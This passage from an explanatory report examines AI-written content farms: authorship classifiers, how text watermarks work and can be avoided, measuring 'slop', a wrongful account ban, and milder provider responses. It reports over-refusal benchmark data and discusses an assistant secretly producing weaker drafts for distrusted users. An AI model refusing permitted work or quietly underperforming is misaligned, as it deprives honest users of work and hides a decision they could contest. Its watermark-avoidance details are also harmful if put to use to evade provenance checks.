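Other differences may have made the task easier. The human writers knew their businesses, while the models had only a brief. The human posts were also years older than the AI posts, which date from August 2026. Madler found that a human post's structure does not indicate when it was published, which makes age a less likely explanation.

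Madler runs Sitefire, which sells a product for making businesses more visible in AI search, and discloses this in the paper. A finding that generic AI posts are easy to recognise could help sell such a product. The two people who checked the scoring model's answers also have ties to the company. Madler has published the prompts, code and summary results, but researchers must request the data on individual posts.

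### Why the test says nothing about spam

Each human post and its five AI versions follow the same ordinary company brief. Madler chose companies that could plausibly find customers through search, so many of the human posts probably aimed to attract search visitors too. The human and AI posts therefore have roughly the same purpose, and the classifier could not learn what a manipulative post looks like. Its score measures only how well it detects AI authorship from structure.

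The test doesn't measure bulk production either. A research pipeline generated all 11,250 AI posts, so the dataset included none that someone had requested individually.

A test of whether text reveals its purpose would need to use the same author throughout. One model could write articles for known content farms and for honest companies, and a classifier could try to tell the two groups apart. The classifier might succeed if the farms' articles contained fake reviews or invented bylines, but it would have no basis for telling articles apart if a farm and an honest company had sent the same request.

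Structural similarity could also mislead somebody looking for sites with a common owner, because two sites may have similarly structured articles only because their separate owners both used AI. In the study, posts from all five models clustered around the same common structures, while human posts tended to have unusual ones. Among the most unusual posts, 146 were human and 2 were AI.

A second classifier predicted the source of each post, either a human or one of the five models. It was right for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for random guessing, and most of its mistakes confused one model with another. A search engine could use these predictions to decide which provider to contact about a site, but the provider would still have to work out which customer was responsible.

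### How a watermark gets into text

A watermark can identify the model more reliably because the provider adds it deliberately. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method developed by Google DeepMind.

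When a model continues "The weather today was cold and…", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the model normally picks between them at random. A watermark replaces the random pick with one determined by a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage contains the choices the key would have produced.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how SynthID-Text does this with a tournament between candidate words. A simplified version with one round works like this:

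1. The model draws two candidates in the usual way, for example "overcast" and "grey".
2. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides a tie.
4. Later, a detector with the same key recalculates the score of every word in a passage and takes the average.

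Unmarked text should have an average score of about 0.5. Marked text averages more because, when the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", both candidates will be "Mathematica", so the winner is equally likely to score 0 or 1, and the word adds nothing to the signal. This is why Anthropic says that factual passages carry less of the watermark.

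Longer passages make the test more reliable because the average score varies less by chance. Suppose a marked text averages 0.55, 0.05 above the unmarked average, because most of its words offered little choice. Over 200 words, the average score of unmarked text typically varies by about 0.035, so a rise of 0.05 could easily be chance. Over 2,000 words it varies by about 0.011, and the same rise is more than four times the usual variation.

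Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56% to 59% of passages twice that length. On computer code, it did barely better than chance. Anthropic's own version may perform differently, and no public tool can test it.

OpenAI has a different method, called textGrain. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that, in the company's tests on psychology passages, the detector found the mark in about 80% of those with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* says these rates also assume a 1% false positive rate. They look much better than SynthID-Text's rates, but the two tests used different models and texts.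 Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that OpenAI's detector does considerably worse on mathematics and recipes. Instructions for descaling a kettle resemble a recipe, so they may also carry a weak mark.

### Who can check for a watermark

By August, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. Signatories commit to providing ways to detect their marks. All three companies in the table have built text watermarks, but none offers the public a way to check ordinary web text.

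| Company | Which text carries a mark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API and cloud companies | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; API output only if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Most text from its AI products | The public detector does not accept text |

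Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups among those who may use the company's detector. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Search engines are not on the list, though Anthropic plans to widen access.

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* quotes OpenAI as saying that these limitations are one reason for restricting access to the detector.

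Google added its watermark to Gemini and published the method in 2024, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reported. Outsiders cannot use the published method to check Gemini's text without Google's key. In October 2026, Google opened a detector to everyone, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* lists only images, video and audio as accepted files. Because Google also runs a search engine, it could presumably look for Gemini's mark in the pages it indexes, but it has not said that it uses the mark to rank them.

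These arrangements leave a farm operator several ways to avoid a mark. On OpenAI's API, the watermark is off unless the operator turns it on. On several older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes settings that control how random the output is. According to Information Age, the legal duty to mark text exempts "very short text", which might include keyword lists and some product blurbs.

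An operator can also use models from several providers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that each company uses its own watermarking method and keys, and no shared detector exists. A search engine would have to check each page with every company's detector, and a negative result from all of them would not show that a person wrote the page.

### What a mark would tell a search engine

If a search engine got access to Anthropic's detector, it could combine the scores from thousands of blurbs on one site, even though a single kettle blurb would be too short to judge. The larger the site, the easier it would be to establish AI authorship. Phrases that recur on every page would add little evidence, because the same key and the same preceding words produce the same scores.

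By checking for the watermark, the search engine could learn that Claude had probably written most of the site, but not whether one customer had ordered all the pages. Anthropic says the watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the chat. If 40 sites about household appliances all carried Claude's watermark, they could belong to 40 shopkeepers or to one operator. Shared advertising accounts or hosting would be better evidence of common ownership.

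If somebody showed Anthropic a farm's website long after the company had deleted its ordinary logs, Anthropic could still establish that Claude was involved, because the watermark stays in the published text. But the watermark doesn't identify the account, so Anthropic would need other evidence to find it.

Nemecek and colleagues describe two ways to design a watermark that does identify customers. The provider could give each customer a separate key and check which one matches, or use a mark that carries a short message, such as an account number. Either would let a provider connect one customer's 70 websites without keeping the articles, but it would also let the provider trace an anonymous blogger or a whistleblower from a published text. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their marks do not identify users. Outsiders cannot verify this, because they cannot distinguish text marked with a separate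 key for each customer from text marked with one shared key.

A mark also doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic says it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Translations carry the mark too, because Claude chooses every word. A retailer who wrote 5,000 product descriptions by hand and had Claude translate them into German would have 5,000 marked pages.

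Editing by a person weakens the mark, so finding it could be slight evidence of carelessness. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and changing 25% of the words cut it to 17%. On those figures, the mark would be about five times as likely to be detected in an unedited draft as in one where an editor had changed a quarter of the words. Google objects to mass-produced text partly because nobody checks it. But a busy shop owner may also publish a good draft unchanged, and a farm operator can run every article through a rewriting tool.

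### Measuring low quality

A direct measure of quality would be more relevant to Google's definition, which asks whether pages help their readers. People often call low-quality AI text "slop". Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism and philosophy what the word means. From the answers they drew up seven kinds of fault:

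- too little information for the length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- bias
- repetitive or templated structure
- poor coherence
- unsuitable tone

Three professional copy-editors then applied the list to news articles and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text struck them as slop, then highlighted the faulty passages.

The editors agreed on which texts were slop about as often as they would have by chance. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of the texts slop. Two people who each did that at random would agree on about 54% of texts, and a kappa of 0.11 corresponds to agreement on about 59%.

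Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look poor when one answer is much rarer than the other. A second statistic that allows for this ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low. Agreement was better on news articles alone.

The editors agreed much more about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages the other highlighted. They also agreed fairly well on whether a text contained factual errors or bias, but not on whether its tone was wrong or it wandered off the subject. Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be labelled slop, so the editors seem to have noticed similar faults but differed over how many made a text slop.

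By contrast, the two people who checked Madler's structural questions reached a kappa of 0.94, though on only 12 posts. People can agree more easily on whether an article repeats its main point at the end than on whether it is any good.

AI judges did no better. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini the same guide as the editors. The models called only 3% to 8% of texts slop and found at most 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. Newer models may do better, but it would be hard to tell because the editors' labels are too inconsistent to judge the models against.

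An automatic quality filter based on the slop label would therefore depend heavily on whose judgement it copied. It could still look for specific faults, particularly factual errors, and an assistant could look for the same faults to improve its own drafts. But if a content farm's kettle article is accurate, concise and relevant, it would not be slop by this definition. A shop owner's own rambling account of limescale might count as slop, since Shaib and colleagues note that human writing can also read that way.

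## Honest marketers: wrongful refusals and milder responses

Neither the text nor the number of requests reliably separates a content farm from an honest business, so any attempt to stop farms will sometimes affect honest businesses. This is most likely to happen to freelancers who write on many subjects, agencies with many clients, shops with thousands of products and firms translating whole websites, because their ordinary work looks like mass production.

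Much marketing copy comes from outside the company that publishes it. Companies in The CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report 2026* outsource about a third of their digital marketing to agencies and other partners. Retailers and wholesalers outsource 57%, though only about 19 of them took part. A provider that investigates an account used to write about kettles may therefore find that an agency runs it, rather than a shop.

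### How common AI writing is in marketing

In January 2026, the CMO Survey, sponsored by Duke University's business school, Deloitte and the American Marketing Association, approached 2,111 marketing leaders at US companies, and 308 answered. Among their companies, 73.9% use AI to create content, up from 49.2% in autumn 2023, but they use generative AI in only 22.4% of their marketing activities. The survey also found that 41.5% try to get their content into AI-generated search results, as some content farms do.

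Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* reports even higher AI use. Orbit Media is a web agency that publishes research as part of its own marketing. Of the 1,042 content marketers it surveyed, 92.4% use AI for blogging, and all but about 23% do at least some keyword research. The average respondent publishes 57 posts a year. An agency ordering posts at that rate for each of thirty clients would order about 140 a month.

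Both surveys asked people who work in marketing, and those who use AI may have been more willing to answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports much lower use among businesses in general, with 17% to 20% using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In retail the share was around 14%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which also draws on Census data, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment.

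The figures are compatible because the Census counts every small business, including many that publish almost nothing. The surveys of marketers are the better guide for a provider, since everyone who orders copy from a model already uses AI. Those customers commonly ask for a draft, a list of keywords or a page that AI search will cite, so such a request barely raises the odds that an account belongs to a farm.

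### Wrongful flags and a wrongful ban

The best public evidence about a provider's mistakes comes from Anthropic's study of Clio. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the ratings for each group of conversations with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Where the classifiers flagged many conversations that the model rated harmless, the flags were probably false positives.

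Requests for help with résumés triggered the classifiers, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. Programmers' questions that touched on security also triggered them, as did the combat statistics of players' Dungeons & Dragons characters. Platformer reports that Anthropic later refined the classifiers.

Marketing copy does not appear among the examples, but this is weak reassurance because the method finds a mistake only where the model and the classifiers disagree. If both had wrongly classified an agency's product blurbs as spam, their agreement would have looked like a success. Somebody would have to check with the agency to find that kind of error.

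A wrongful ban can do more damage than a wrongful flag. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo in April 2026. Anthropic sent an email mentioning a breach of the usage policy, without saying which rule had been broken or what anyone had done. About 60 employees lost the tools, saved conversations and connections to other software that they used every day. The company could appeal only through a Google Form.

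Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X, and the story spread. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic had acted on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. Other users said they had been submitting the same form for months without success, though nobody has checked their explanations of why they lost access.

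The case shows how a mistaken ban harms a business, and how hard it is for a customer to defend itself without knowing the accusation. For example, an agency in Belo's position would not know to point to its clients' websites if it didn't know the provider suspected it of running a content farm. Tom's Hardware reports no link to content spam, so the case does not show that Anthropic mistakes marketers for content farms.

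### What refusal benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks measure excessive refusal by counting how often a model turns down harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of these in August. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark, and at most 1.7% in OKTest and CoCoNot. On FalseReject, a newer benchmark, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%.

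Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed *FalseReject* to be hard. They had one model write harmless prompts that looked harmful, then kept only those that at least one of four other models refused. The results show how models handle requests chosen to confuse them, and models presumably refuse a copywriter's everyday requests far less often.

No benchmark of excessive refusal from 2025 or 2026 appears to include bulk copywriting. FalseReject has 44 topics, ranging from personal insults to the operation of dangerous machinery. The closest to a content farm's work is "False Advertising", taken from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which defines it as advertising harmful or unhealthy products, such as tobacco and payday loans. *OR-Bench* (2024) has ten categories, including deception and illegal acts, but none for spam or marketing. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research, and *Blind Refusal*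 (2026) covers requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules.

Refusal rates vary too much between subjects for results on other subjects to show how often a model turns away an honest marketer, such as a franchise that wants a page for each branch. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of Anthropic's own harmless prompts, mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. On the RefusalBench leaderboard, the same model refused 33% of harmless biology prompts, while some other models refused none. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 0.08% for Opus 4.1, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of any recent model.

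Stricter training could make such refusals more common. *Blind Refusal* cites a study of 32 models in which rankings by safety and by excessive refusal were strongly correlated (0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). The link is not inevitable, but a provider that trains its model to resist spam should expect to lose some honest copywriters unless it tests for wrongful refusals.

A useful test would put the same request in several settings. For example, it might ask a model to write a kettle blurb from a retailer's specifications, from an agency's thin brief, and in the voice of an invented buyer. The model should complete the first two and decline to invent the buyer. It should also lose marks for asking a question when the requester is software that cannot answer. The test would cover only the assistant's responses. To measure wrongful bans, a provider would have to sample the accounts it had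 suspended and investigate each one thoroughly.

### Seven possible responses

Refusals and bans are the harshest responses available. The table compares them with milder ones, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Who acts | Cost to an honest user | Effect on a content farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the piece well | Assistant | None | Little; the farm gets a better article |
| Ask for product facts or the intended reader | Assistant | A minute or two, often repaid by a better draft | Slows an operator who has no facts |
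| Decline only invented reviews or credentials | Assistant | Small; the user supplies real ones or leaves a gap | Removes the false parts unless another model writes them |
| Limit the rate | Provider | Small for most, serious for a large catalogue | Delays the work; more accounts get round it |
| Verify the business | Provider | Paperwork, and some loss of privacy | Makes banned accounts harder to replace |
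| Send to human review | Provider | A stranger may read confidential work | Can uncover deception, but slowly |
| Suspend, with reasons and an appeal | Provider | Lost work until the provider corrects a mistake | Stops one account |

If the assistant writes for a suspected content farm, it should write well rather than badly on purpose. If it quietly gave weaker drafts to customers it distrusted, a misjudged shop owner would pay for poor work without knowing there was a decision to appeal. An open refusal would at least let her go elsewhere.

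Questions about the product suit honest marketers because the answers improve the article. In Orbit Media's survey, about 14% of marketers reported strong results, whether or not they used AI. Those with a human editor were nearly twice as likely to do so, and those who published original research were about 50% more likely. Marketers were judging their own results, and better-funded teams may do more of everything, but the figures suggest that a draft gains most from what only the business can add. For the kettle shop, that might be the number of returned kettles that only needed descaling.

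A yes-or-no benchmark would miss responses that decline only part of a request, so Zhang and colleagues also counted "safe partial compliance", in which a model avoids the harmful part and still helps. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 gave a useful answer to 99.7% of the harmless prompts, though it fully complied with only 87.5%. If a content farm requested the kettle guide, the assistant could write it but leave the author's name and qualifications blank.

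A model that raises a concern about content farms should do so briefly. Zhang and colleagues train models to set out the safe and unsafe meanings of a request, answer the safe one, explain the risk and close with a caution. This may suit a question about medicines, but if a model did it for each of a retailer's 5,000 product descriptions, the retailer would have to delete the same warning about content farms from every one.

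Rate limits affect honest customers unevenly. Suppose a provider allowed 100 articles a day. A farm that wanted 9,000 would need 90 days, and the agency with thirty clients would never reach the limit. But a new shop with 5,000 products would wait 50 days for its descriptions. The provider could publish the limit and raise it for any customer that shows it has the products. Then mainly the few customers who need high volumes would have to verify themselves, and a freelancer who started last month, with no company number or website, could keep working without doing so.

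Human review is more accurate than an automatic check but expensive. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the check with a 1% false positive rate flagged 14,450. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks for one person. A provider would probably start with the accounts that showed signs of deception and leave those that had only sent many requests.

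Suspension needs the most certainty, above 95% on the earlier figures. Google similarly set its video system to let more spam through to spare legitimate creators. A content farm is also not an emergency, so there is time to hear the customer's side first. If the farm publishes 300 articles a day, a day's notice allows 300 more, which does little harm. The same delay could be reckless with someone who seemed to be building a weapon.

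The notice should name the rule and give examples of the conduct, so that an honest customer can explain that conduct. It need not reveal the thresholds that triggered the check, since revealing them would mostly help content-farm operators stay below them. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal within a stated time. Meanwhile, the customer should be able to download its saved work. Belo's employees apparently could not access theirs.

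### A request for 40 city pages

Suppose a user pastes in a list of 40 cities and asks for a 500-word page about emergency plumbing in each, with the same phone number at the top. The assistant writes the first page straight away so that the user has something to work with. It then asks what a customer in each city would get, such as a local branch, a plumber who lives nearby or a fixed call-out price, and warns that Google may treat near-identical pages as doorway abuse.

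A franchise manager who requests 40 city pages can easily answer when the assistant asks what the company offers in each city. She says it has branches in 31 of them and serves the other nine from the nearest branch, and she attaches a spreadsheet of addresses, opening hours and prices. The assistant writes 31 pages that differ where the branches differ, and one page for the other nine cities. She gets 32 pages instead of 40, but readers in every city can find out who will come and what it will cost.

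An honest freelancer may have no answer except that the client sent only the list and wants the pages by Thursday. A lot of freelance work arrives this way, though the reply could sound evasive. The assistant can write a page with marked gaps for the local details and a short list of questions for him to forward to the client. If he says he has no time for that, it can still write plain, accurate pages and repeat once that they may not rank.

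Now suppose the user sells leads, employs no plumbers and passes each call to whichever firm pays most. If he admits this, the assistant can suggest one page that describes the service truthfully and lists the cities. If he insists on 40 pages, it can write them, provided that each states that the company will refer callers to an independent plumber. He may get fewer calls, but readers would know they were ringing a referral service.

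He might instead ask the assistant to make up a family firm for every city, with a founder's name and a street address. The assistant should decline that part and offer the truthful version, whether or not he runs a content farm.

He could also lie by saying that he has a branch in every city and pasting in the addresses of 40 office buildings. An assistant without web access couldn't tell him from the franchise manager, so the question wouldn't stop him from getting the pages. But a reviewer could check the addresses if the account later came under investigation, and false ones would be much better evidence of deception than the number of pages.

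### Are the questions worth asking?

Operators can learn to give good answers, which is a serious objection to relying on questions. How much a question helps depends on how often dishonest users lie convincingly. Suppose that half of all requests for 40 city pages come from people building doorway pages, that 70% of honest users can supply local details, and that 20% of dishonest users fake them. An answer with details would then lower the probability that the user is dishonest from 50% to 22%, and an answer without them would raise it to 73%.

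If operators improved and 60% of them faked the details, the same convincing answer would lower the probability only to 46%, so the question would be nearly useless as a test. Faking the details is easy, since another model could invent 40 branches in seconds.

Detection is only part of the reason to ask for details. The details improve the franchise manager's page even if other users lie, and asking lets the assistant warn an honest but careless user before they publish something that Google may demote. The provider should treat an answer as something to check, never as enough to clear a user. It also shouldn't count a missing answer heavily against anyone, because on these figures 30% of honest users couldn't supply the details either.

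### Monitoring and privacy

Marketers give assistants material their clients want to keep private, such as descriptions of unreleased products, planned prices and unpublished complaints. A provider has to process that material to look for content farms across accounts, and sometimes an employee has to read it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find a system like Clio invasive. Platformer points out that another company could use similar technology to analyse customers for advertising or surveillance.

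Anthropic's main reply is that analysts ordinarily see summaries of large groups of conversations, not individual ones. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the groups that analysts would see. That result doesn't apply to the search for abuse, because safety runs omit both the final check for private details and the minimum group size.

A better approach is for the provider to investigate in stages, starting with the least intrusive. It can begin with counts and billing records, which it needs anyway, then compare automatic summaries, and have a person read requests only when there is already evidence of linked accounts or deception. A content farm does far less harm than a weapon, so it justifies less reading of innocent people's work, and a provider could reasonably accept that some farms will go undiscovered.

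But stopping early hurts the same honest customers, because a reviewer who sees only that an account sent 5,000 similar requests can't see that each one contained a real product's specifications. The retailer might rather let a stranger read ten blurbs than lose its account. When suspicion is the only reason for looking, the provider could ask the customer first and let it choose which examples to send, though a content farm would choose its best.

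### The cost to people who search

When providers are lenient with content farms, searchers get worse pages and honest publishers' work drops down the results. Neither group has a contract with the provider or a way to appeal. Providers have a financial reason to be lenient, since they keep their customers and earn money from every article a farm orders.

The harm is real but small for each visitor. Williams-Cook's test site drew about 100 visits a day from Google at its peak. If each visitor had wasted a minute, the public would have lost nearly 12 hours a week. If the mistaken Belo ban took one working hour from each of 60 employees, it wasted as much time as five weeks of visits to the site. This comparison doesn't count the harm from false information or from visitors missing better pages, and a farm with far more visitors would waste more time than the ban did.

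Search engines can handle part of this problem, since they see the finished pages and can demote a whole site without cutting anyone off from their tools. But they do it imperfectly, so providers can't leave the whole problem to them. In He and Govindan's study, Bing ranked AI-dominated sites only slightly below others, though many of those sites belonged to ordinary businesses.

A provider can be lenient towards plain articles and still be strict where honest customers have little to lose. It can refuse to invent reviewers and experts for anyone, and it can close networks of accounts that hide a common owner. Some farms would continue to publish accurate but unnecessary articles about products such as kettles, and people searching for help would have to scroll past them. To prevent that as well, the provider would have to turn away some honest shops that sell those products.
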